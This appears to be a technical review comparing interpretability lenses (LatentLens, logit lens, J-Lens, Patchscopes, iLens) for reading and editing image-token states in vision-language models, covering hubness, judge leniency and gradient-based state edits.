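LatentLens's lead over the other two lenses may come partly from its word list. Its labels all come from image captions, and the judge always received them as whole words. The other lenses choose from the full vocabulary, which includes word fragments and pieces of code. For one patch in Llama 3 with DINOv2, LatentLens returned "a woman in a tan blazer", while EmbeddingLens returned "o", "k" and "Drawable". Restricting all three lenses to the words in the captions would show how much of the lead remains.

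### Image tokens that resemble middle-layer text

Because the index covers eight layers, LatentLens also shows which layer's text an image token resembles. In OLMo with SigLIP, most nearest neighbours of image tokens at the input come from layer 8, not from the first layers as one would expect. From layer 8 onward, the image tokens match text from their own layer. In Qwen2 with SigLIP, the closest text comes from layer 16 whatever the image token's layer. In all six finished models, image tokens at the input match text from a later layer, though in Qwen2-VL this is only layer 4. Krojer and colleagues call this pattern the Mid-Layer Leap.

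Their explanation is that the image encoder has already given each image token information about the rest of the image before the token reaches the language model. A word enters the language model as a fixed vector, the same in every sentence, and gains information about the surrounding words over several layers. An image token therefore resembles a word that the language model has processed through several layers.

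The way the tokens change across layers fits this account. In the controlled models, a text token's similarity to its own input vector often falls below 0.4 by layer 4, while image tokens often stay above 0.8 until the middle layers. However, image token vectors are much longer, often 10 to 100 times, so each layer changes their direction less. Their stability may therefore have more to do with length than with context. Length would also explain why image tokens in some models match the same text layer throughout, since a vector whose direction hardly changes keeps the same neighbours.

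Other researchers have described image tokens as becoming more like language inside the model. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) found that image tokens were poorly aligned with word embeddings at the input but often readable at the output, and concluded that the language model actively translates them. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) projected image and text states from each layer into three dimensions and found that the two groups gradually merge.

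These observations are compatible with the middle-layer match. If image tokens start out close to layer-8 text and barely change, a comparison within each layer will show image and text tokens converging, mostly because the text tokens change between their embeddings and layer 8.

A state's layer is therefore a poor guide to its format. The logit lens assumes shared coordinates, meaning that every layer uses the same directions as the output. LatentLens requires only that one of the eight saved layers use the same directions as the image token, whatever layer that token is at. An image token at layer 0 can be unreadable with the logit lens and still contain recognisable content, in a format that text reaches only several layers later.

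Evidence that doesn't rely on captions supports the claim about layer 0. Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, studied the attention heads that vision-language models use to transcribe written words in pictures. Each head applies a fixed matrix to whatever it attends to. The researchers added up the matrices of the top tenth of these heads to get a single matrix L, and computed

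verbalization lens(h) = logit lens(L h)

In the common scheme, ignoring normalisation, this replaces the logit lens's reference vectors with versions transformed by L. The heads had been selected only for their ability to transcribe text, but at layer 0 of Qwen3-VL-8B the new lens returned "cloud" for a patch of clouds, where the plain logit lens returned noise. The content was already present at the input, and a linear map could decode it.

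### Written words in pictures

Pictures of text are a useful test because it is clear which word a patch shows. In OLMo with CLIP, LatentLens returned the words in the picture. The logit lens returned continuations of those words, such as the "es" and "potato" mentioned earlier for "couch" (as in "couches" and "couch potato"). On other patches, it returned the next word in the picture.

The frozen layers learned next-token prediction on text, and they apply the same operations to any vector that resembles "couch". The readout "potato" is therefore fairly good evidence that the model has recognised the word, but it doesn't describe the patch. A test that accepts only the exact name, like the one behind the 23.7% figure for LLaVA, counts such a readout as a failure.

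LatentLens avoids this problem because it labels each saved state with the word at that position, not the word the model predicts next. The prediction can still affect which states match, since late-layer text states contain predictions too. Two words with the same likely continuation could therefore have similar states.

LatentLens can pick up upcoming words in speech models. Sternberg and colleagues used a variant with one averaged vector per word and layer. On short synthetic prompts in their main model, the top ten candidates included the spoken word for 68% of words and the *next* word for 41%, compared with 62% and 24% for the logit lens. On natural speech, however, the logit lens found the spoken word in 72% of cases, compared with 40% for the variant. The variant ranks only a limited bank of words, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but LatentLens is evidently not the better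 choice for every kind of token.

### Hub neighbours

In three of the finished models (Qwen2-VL 7B, Qwen2.5-VL 32B and LLaVA-NeXT 34B), LatentLens did much worse at some layers than at others. Krojer and colleagues first left this as an open question. In a November 2026 update, they traced the drops to a few saved text states that had become the nearest neighbours of most image tokens, whatever the picture showed.

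This is a common problem in nearest-neighbour searches. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (2026) describes hubness as the tendency of a few points near the centre of the data to appear in many other points' neighbour lists, a tendency that grows with the number of dimensions. *GICDM* (2026) measured hubness in several image encoders. Even in the least affected case, the most popular 1% of points appeared among other points' five nearest neighbours over four times as often as the average point, and 10% of points never appeared.

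A toy example shows how a hub can rank above the right word. Suppose all image tokens share a large first number, so that a patch of a cat is (10, 2) and a patch of a dog is (10, −2). The saved text states are (1, 3) for "cat", (1, −3) for "dog" and (3, 0) for an unrelated word. The cat patch has a cosine similarity of 0.50 to "cat" and 0.98 to the unrelated word. The unrelated word is the closest match for the dog patch too, because its state points in the direction that all image tokens share.

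The correction standardises every dimension:

z = (h − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average of that dimension and σ its standard deviation. Krojer and colleagues calculate both separately for image tokens and for text states, using inputs other than the ones they test. If the image tokens in the example have averages of (10, 0) and standard deviations of (1, 2), the cat patch becomes (0, 1). If the text states have averages of (1, 0) and standard deviations of (1, 3), "cat" also becomes (0, 1) and the unrelated word becomes (2, 0). The patch now has a similarity of 1 to "cat" and 0 to the unrelated word.

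On the three real models, standardisation removed the drops, and 50% to 80% of the tokens were interpretable at every layer. The lens had caused the low scores, and the image tokens were no less word-like at those layers. Standardisation does add a small assumption. Like the constant in the tuned lens, it shifts the states before the comparison. It can't correct a rotation, because it treats each dimension separately.

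Hubs may have distorted other results. Feucht and colleagues reported in September that their verbalization lens beat LatentLens by 40.5 points on LLaVA-NeXT 34B and matched or beat it on three other models. They filtered out nearest neighbours that were blank spaces, but that leaves hubs that are real words. Standardising the vectors could therefore remove much of the 40.5-point gap. The middle-layer comparison is also worth repeating with standardised vectors, since a hub saved at layer 16 would make every image token seem to match layer 16.

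(Standardisation isn't the only remedy. *MINER* (2026), a system for matching pictures with text, lowers the score of any item that is very similar to its ten nearest queries, which penalises hubs directly.)

### How easily a wrong readout could pass

A token counts as interpretable if the judge accepts any one of five words. If each word had an independent 10% chance of being accepted by luck, 41% of tokens would pass, and at 20%, 67% would. The criteria also make lucky matches easy, because the box covers nine patches and the judge can accept as an abstract match "anything deemed semantically related to the region or the whole image context". Concrete words made up roughly 65% to 75% of the accepted ones, so most matches did name something in the box, though words like "white" and "background" fit many pictures.

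The natural control would be to show the judge five words from a patch in a different picture. Krojer and colleagues don't report this test, but two of their other experiments, both with OLMo and CLIP, roughly indicate the chance level. The fully trained model scored 72.3%.

In the first, they tested the adapter after only 100 training steps. LatentLens scored about 12%, which they call near-random. The word list and the judge were the same as before, so they can't produce a high score on their own.

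In the second, they trained the adapter only to predict whether an object was at the top or bottom of the picture. The score fell by 34 points, to about 38%, and none of the top five words matched those of the original model. The few accepted words were generic, such as "upper", "background" and "outside". Some of these may be correct, since the model had to learn about position, so 38% probably overestimates chance. Still, a model can reach more than half of the original score without naming any objects.

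The corpus-size test also suggests that the measure is lenient. The average for three of the models was 71.6% with the full index, 67.3% with a random 1% of it (only about 250 MB), and 58.4% with 0.1%. Such a small index must often lack a precise description, so the judge evidently accepted vaguer ones.

These weaknesses affect the 68% figure more than the comparison between the lenses, since the judge applied the same rules to all three. They also limit how much one can trust the details of a readout. When Krojer and colleagues retrained the adapter for OLMo and CLIP from a different random start, the score stayed the same, but on average only 2.5 of the top five words stayed the same. Many of the new words had similar meanings to the old ones, so for the church tower, "clocks" is more trustworthy than "gold".

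The captions also limit the results. LatentLens always returns its closest match, even if nothing in the index describes the patch, and Visual Genome has little on subjects such as scientific images. About half of the matched words are nouns, which may reflect the captions more than the image tokens. In a small experiment, Krojer and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the captions matched to 20 image tokens and kept the versions with the highest similarity. The similarity rose for 17 tokens, and the top word changed for seven of them, so the top word depends partly on which captions the index contains.

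Krojer and colleagues leave open whether the model uses what LatentLens finds. They tried setting either interpretable or uninterpretable image tokens to zero to see which damaged the captions more, but some models behaved strangely and they published no results from this experiment.

Feucht and colleagues have causal evidence for their own lens. They passed a word's unembedding row through an approximate inverse of L to get a direction for that word. For a picture of an ant, they subtracted the "ant" direction at every layer and image position and added the "iPod" direction four times as strongly. Qwen3-VL-2B then described the picture as an iPod resting on a green plant stem. Across 256 pictures, such edits worked better than edits that used the unembedding rows directly.

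The model therefore responds to word-like directions in its image tokens. The edits changed all layers at once, so they don't show that the content at layer 0 matters by itself. They also didn't use any of LatentLens's saved states. One could test LatentLens in the same way by replacing the state of "clocks" from a caption with that of another word, only at the input, and checking whether the model's description of the tower changes.

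## iLens: running the remaining layers on one token alone

iLens, a method by Banayeeanzade and colleagues, runs one token's state through all the model's remaining layers while blocking information from other tokens. Unlike LatentLens, it needs no outside examples. Two earlier methods, J-Lens and Patchscopes, also use the later layers, and iLens is designed to avoid a weakness of each.

### J-Lens

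The logit lens leaves out the later layers, whereas J-Lens replaces them with an estimate of their average effect. A small change to a state at layer l changes the model's final states at the same position and at every later one. The Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives, gives the size of these changes. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and over 1,000 text prompts:

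J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t, with t′ ≥ t

J-Lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l h_l))

Here t is the position of the state, and t′ is the position of the final state it affects. If J_l is the identity matrix, the formula gives the logit lens. Because the average includes later positions, J-Lens can also return words that the model might output later.

A single matrix can't reproduce a step that depends on a combination of features. Suppose a state records whether a patch contains fur and whether it contains pointed ears, each as 1 or 0. A later MLP adds max(0, fur + ears − 1) to the score for "cat". The derivative with respect to each feature is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.25 if a quarter of the states in the average have both. J-Lens then adds 0.5 for a patch with fur and ears and 0.25 for a patch with fur alone, while the MLP adds 1 for the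 first and 0 for the second.

This kind of error should grow with the number of layers the matrix replaces. *Understanding AI from the Inside* puts the informative range in Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. Earlier layers give noise, and later layers show little besides the upcoming output. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) describes J-Lens as a first-order approximation to the average of the current and future final states, and links the early noise to the error of that approximation. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) criticises a similar explanation for assuming normally distributed states, because real states contain a few activations that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

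### Patchscopes

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) keeps the later layers but changes the prompt around the state. It runs the model on a second prompt, replaces the state of a placeholder token with the state to be read, and lets the model continue. One prompt lists a few words, each followed by an arrow and the same word again, which encourages the model to name what the inserted state represents. Another lists names with short descriptions, to get the model to describe it.

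They used the second kind of prompt on the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B. The state from layers 1 and 2 produced "Country in the United Kingdom", which describes only Wales. Layer 4 produced a description of a royal title, and layer 6 described Diana herself, with her birth and death years. These outputs show that the last token's state gradually incorporates the words before it, at depths where the logit lens mostly fails.

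The years probably weren't in the layer-6 state, since the layers after the insertion can add facts Vicuna learned in training, such as when Diana lived. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this. They claim only that nothing more from the *original* prompt can enter the readout, and that the model can decode the information from the state using its later layers.

The same problem affects their comparison with linear probes. On GPT-J, Patchscopes identified a country's currency from the country's hidden state 51.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a probe. But a model that can read the country's name from the hidden state can supply the currency from its own knowledge, as Llama did in the experiments by Li and colleagues.

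In Patchscopes, the placeholder can attend to the words of the new prompt, making them a second source of outside information that can influence the readout.

### Isolating one token

iLens removes this second source. In an ordinary attention layer, the weight that position t gives to position j is

α_tj = exp(s_tj) / Σ_i exp(s_ti)

where s_tj is the match between the query at t and the key at j. If t may attend only to itself, the sum has one term, and the weight is exp(s_tt) / exp(s_tt) = 1, whatever the score. Each attention head then returns the token's own value vector. The queries, the keys and the token's position in the text no longer matter. The output matrix of the attention layer, the MLPs, the normalisations and the residual connections all still work as usual.

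If x is the isolated state, each remaining layer computes

u_l = x_(l−1) + w_l · Attn_l(norm(x_(l−1)))

x_l = u_l + w_l · MLP_l(norm(u_l))

starting from the state under study. The model's normal output head then converts the last x into words. With every w_l set to 1, this is the same as running the remaining layers on a sequence of one token, which Banayeeanzade and colleagues confirmed layer by layer. With every w_l set to 0, it is the logit lens.

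The weights w_l can optionally damp the late layers, which push a state towards the next token and can hide the concept researchers are looking for. By default, w_l is 1 up to 80% of the model's depth and then falls linearly to 0.01. In a 40-layer model, it would be 1 up to layer 32, about 0.5 at layer 36 and 0.01 at layer 40. On two text tasks, damping helped iLens find the intended concept, while the undamped computation was better at predicting the next token. The best setting varied by task. On images, damping only the MLPs worked slightly better than damping both parts of each layer (59.2% against 57.1% on the main measure described below).

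iLens needs no training and no example prompts, but it still reads a single row of token scores. Banayeeanzade and colleagues accept only forms of a word that the tokeniser keeps whole, so the method has the same trouble with longer words as J-Lens.

An isolated state may also become unlike anything in the model's training. If a token normally gives 5% of its attention in a head to itself and 95% to other tokens, isolation multiplies its own contribution by 20 and removes everything else. Training does include a similar case, because the first token of every text can attend only to itself. But many language models treat the first token as a special case, and there is no reason to expect an image token from the middle of a picture to resemble it. The results below indicate that isolation doesn't ruin the readout, but a failed readout could come from this mismatch rather than from missing content.

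### Results on images

Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested 12 vision-language models and two unified models, Show-o2-7B and OmniGen2, which can both understand and generate images. The tests used only the understanding pathway, so the results don't cover what happens when these models generate images.

Each of the five tasks had 50 samples. The first two used CLEVR, a set of computer-generated pictures of simple objects, and asked for an object's shape or its colour. The third asked for the class of an object in a COCO photo. The last two used Visual Genome and asked for an object's attribute, such as "tall", or for the verb connecting two objects, such as "hold" for a man holding a pole.

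The main measure is Pass@10. At a given layer, an object counts as a hit if the right word is among the top ten tokens for at least one of its image tokens. Pass@10 averages the hits over objects and all layers but the last, so a score of 50% could mean that every object was readable in half of those layers. First emergence depth is the first layer with a hit, as a percentage of the model's depth. It is 100% if there is never a hit, and lower values are better.

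The table gives Pass@10 followed by first emergence depth, averaged over the five tasks.

| Method | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Show-o2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 21.1% / 68.1% | 23.6% / 66.9% | 15.8% / 71.4% |
| J-Lens | 13.3% / 82.4% | 38.8% / 55.2% | 47.6% / 50.6% |
| Patchscopes | 25.1% / 56.2% | 57.5% / 38.2% | 54.4% / 42.2% |
| iLens | 54.7% / 30.6% | 60.7% / 24.6% | 79.0% / 16.2% |

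Across all 14 models, iLens averaged 56.6% on Pass@10 and J-Lens averaged 31.2%. iLens's lead over Patchscopes varied widely by model. It was almost 30 points on Qwen3-VL-8B but only three on Qwen3.5-9B, where the two methods nearly tied on COCO objects (80.8% and 80.0%). On another model, Patchscopes scored higher than iLens (57.9% and 52.9%).

### How much a hit proves

An object usually covers many image tokens, and a match on any one of them is enough. As with internal confidence, each extra token adds another chance of a lucky match, which favors large objects over small ones.

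The CLEVR tasks are especially lenient because CLEVR has only three shapes and eight colours, so a list of ten words can include all the shapes or all the colours. A lens that returned "cube", "sphere" and "cylinder" for every object would score 100% on shape. The prompt makes such lists more likely because it includes the phrase "the shape and color of the objects" in its instruction to describe them, and it comes before the picture, so the image tokens can attend to it. Scoring each object against the label of a different object would show how many hits come from such lists.

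This can't explain the whole result. On COCO, which has 80 classes, iLens reached 77.1% with Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 51.9% for Patchscopes and 38.8% for the logit lens. iLens scored lower on attributes (40.4%) and verbs (18.9%).

The probabilities are much less impressive than the ranks. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also report Confidence, the probability of the right word averaged over the object's tokens and over the layers. For iLens it was 7.8% on Qwen3-VL-8B and 6.1% over all 14 models, compared with 4.0% for J-Lens over the same 14. So iLens gives "cat" a low probability at a typical token on a cat, although "cat" often ranks in the top ten somewhere on the animal. Confidence is more relevant than rank for finding out what a particular patch holds.

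Some of iLens's lead may also come from weak baselines. J-Lens should improve on the logit lens, but it did worse on Qwen3-VL-8B. Huang and Wang (2026) offer reasons in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* why the original J-Lens method suits language models better than vision-language models. Averaging over all positions equally makes sense when every position is text. In a vision-language model, image tokens often far outnumber text tokens and would dominate the average, even though the model generates no text at image positions.

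Their version of J-Lens uses questions about pictures instead of plain text. It gives image, text and formatting tokens equal weight and measures only effects on text positions. Before reading an image token, it subtracts the average state of ordinary photos. Without this step, the same uninformative words ranked highest for different pictures, which resembles the hub problem in LatentLens. Comparing iLens with this version would be fairer. LatentLens, which made most image tokens readable even in early layers, would be another strong competitor, but Banayeeanzade and colleagues didn't include it.

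### Results on text

iLens has a smaller advantage on text. Over 18 language models and five tasks, it averaged 24.5% on Pass@10, compared with 16.8% for J-Lens. On Qwen3.5-9B, iLens scored 25.9%, compared with 23.9% for Patchscopes and 23.2% for J-Lens. On Qwen3-4B, Patchscopes scored higher than iLens, 22.9% to 19.7%.

The scores behind these averages differ widely between tasks. On sums such as (2 + 3) × 4, where the target is an intermediate result or the pending operation, Patchscopes found the target in 62.0% of cases on Qwen3.5-9B and iLens in 32.3%. On misspelled words, where the target is the intended word, comparing the state with the model's input embeddings scored 82.1% and iLens 15.6%. On questions that need an unstated intermediate step, such as "Mars" in the question about the colour of the fourth planet, J-Lens did better than iLens on two of the five models in the main comparison.

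Part of the gap between images and text comes from the scoring. A text task usually scores one position, or the best of a few, while an object covers many tokens. The design of iLens probably contributes too. To get from "the planet fourth from the Sun" to "Mars", the model has to combine several words. If the last position hasn't received information from all of them by the layer under study, iLens prevents it from receiving the rest. An image token needs less from other positions, because the image encoder has already mixed in information from the rest of the picture.

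### Recoverable or already represented

The isolation guarantees that everything specific to this prompt in the readout came through the chosen state, but that state may not yet have represented the word iLens returns. In the toy example, iLens would return "cat" from a state that records only fur and pointed ears, because a later MLP combines the two features. Similarly, the whole model can recover "cat" from the raw pixels of a photo, even though the pixels don't represent the concept of a cat.

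This changes the meaning of first emergence depth. When iLens decodes "cat" from layer 3, it has run the token through all the later layers, which the logit lens skips. An earlier hit with iLens is therefore no evidence that the model forms the concept at layer 3.

If no token ever took in information from another, the isolated run would be identical to the ordinary one, and iLens would return the same ten words from every starting layer before damping begins. Any change in the readout across those layers must therefore come from attention. Either the token has taken in information from its neighbours or the prompt, or the isolated run has given the token's own content a different weight. A curve of iLens scores over depth thus mostly shows when a token has received the information it needs, and gives little evidence of when the model works out the answer.

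Testing whether early states already represent a concept requires a readout method that can do less computation of its own. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, used two such methods on GLM-5.2, a frozen 743-billion-parameter language model that they connected to an image encoder through a small trained adapter. They wanted to know whether the language model builds concepts from simple visual features or only translates concepts already in the adapter's output.

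For a photo of a dog on grass, "grass" ranked above "dog" on every patch in the logit lens's early-layer readouts, and "dog" ranked higher on the dog's patches only from the middle layers. With a Jacobian lens, "dog" ranked higher on those patches from layer 12 of 78, while "grass" still ranked higher on the grass patches. A linear probe on the adapter's output separated objects from background with an AUROC of 0.96, and later layers improved on this by at most 0.03. Lee and colleagues conclude that the adapter supplies the concepts and the language model translates them into its vocabulary.

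This makes it more plausible that iLens, too, mostly translates when it reads an early image token. But the evidence comes from an easier problem, where the only options were "dog" and "grass". Telling an object from its background doesn't require knowing what the object is. A Jacobian lens also includes some of the later layers' work, since it gives a patch with fur a partial score for "cat". A harder test would train a linear probe on early image tokens to tell cats from other furry animals with pointed ears. If the probe failed where iLens succeeded, the later layers would probably be computing the concept.

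### Editing a state with gradients

Banayeeanzade and colleagues also use the isolated computation to edit states. They first define a score for a word c, its log-odds:

S(h) = z_c − log Σ_(j≠c) exp(z_j)

where z holds the model's token scores when the chosen state is h. A probability of 99% corresponds to a score of about 4.6, and 1% to about −4.6. Let g be the gradient of S, the direction in which a small change to h raises the score fastest. If S were a straight-line function of h, the smallest change that reaches a target score S* would be

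h′ = h + g · (S* − S(h)) / (‖g‖² + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose that S(h) is −5.4, S* is 4.6 and g is (3, 4). The gap is 10 and ‖g‖² is 25, so the edit adds 0.4 times g, or (1.2, 1.6). To replace "red" with "blue", the method first lowers "red" towards 1% and then raises "blue" towards 99%.

The score has to concern the model's answer, which comes later in the prompt than the edited token, so the researchers extend the isolated path. The edited token still attends only to itself, but the tokens after it may attend to it and to each other, up to the position where the answer begins. After computing the edit, the researchers put the new state back into the ordinary model, with normal attention and no damping, to generate the answer, so the result can't come from the isolation itself.

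In the visual test, the models had to name the colour and shape of a single CLEVR object. The edit aimed at a different colour and shape, and the researchers scored it as

½ (change for the new answer − change for the old answer)

averaged over the layers where they tried it. Counting only top-ranked answers, iLens scored about 50% on OmniGen2, and the best competing method less than 10%.

A score of 50% could mean that half the edits worked, or that every edit removed the old answer but none made the new one rank first. The separate results suggest that something like the second case partly explains the scores. In both unified models, the edits strongly suppressed the old answer, but their success at producing the new one varied more between models and measures.

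On text, iLens scored 27.9 points on Qwen3.5-9B, counting any answer among the top ten tokens. The edit from the original J-Lens work, which swaps the strengths of two word directions and leaves the rest of the state unchanged, scored 4.7. The J-Lens readout with the new gradient formula scored 10.2.

These comparisons favour iLens in two ways. Its gradient targets the answer, while the J-Lens gradient targets the readout of the edited token, and iLens did consistently worse when its gradient targeted that readout. The scores also average over all layers, including the early ones where J-Lens is known to be noisy. In their own experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues made the swap at every token position, and the new word reached the top five outputs in 88% of trials.

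The edits show that changing a single layer's state at the object's tokens can change the model's answers about the object. They are weaker evidence about how the model stores a colour. ProjectAway removes a fixed word vector, so its success is evidence about that vector. The gradient method computes a new direction for every state and question, and it will use any direction that raises the score, even one the model doesn't normally use for colour. A test would be to compute an edit from "red" to "yellow" with the usual question, then ask which fruit has the same colour as the object. If the model answered "lemon", the edit would have changed the colour the model represents, not just the word it was about to output.
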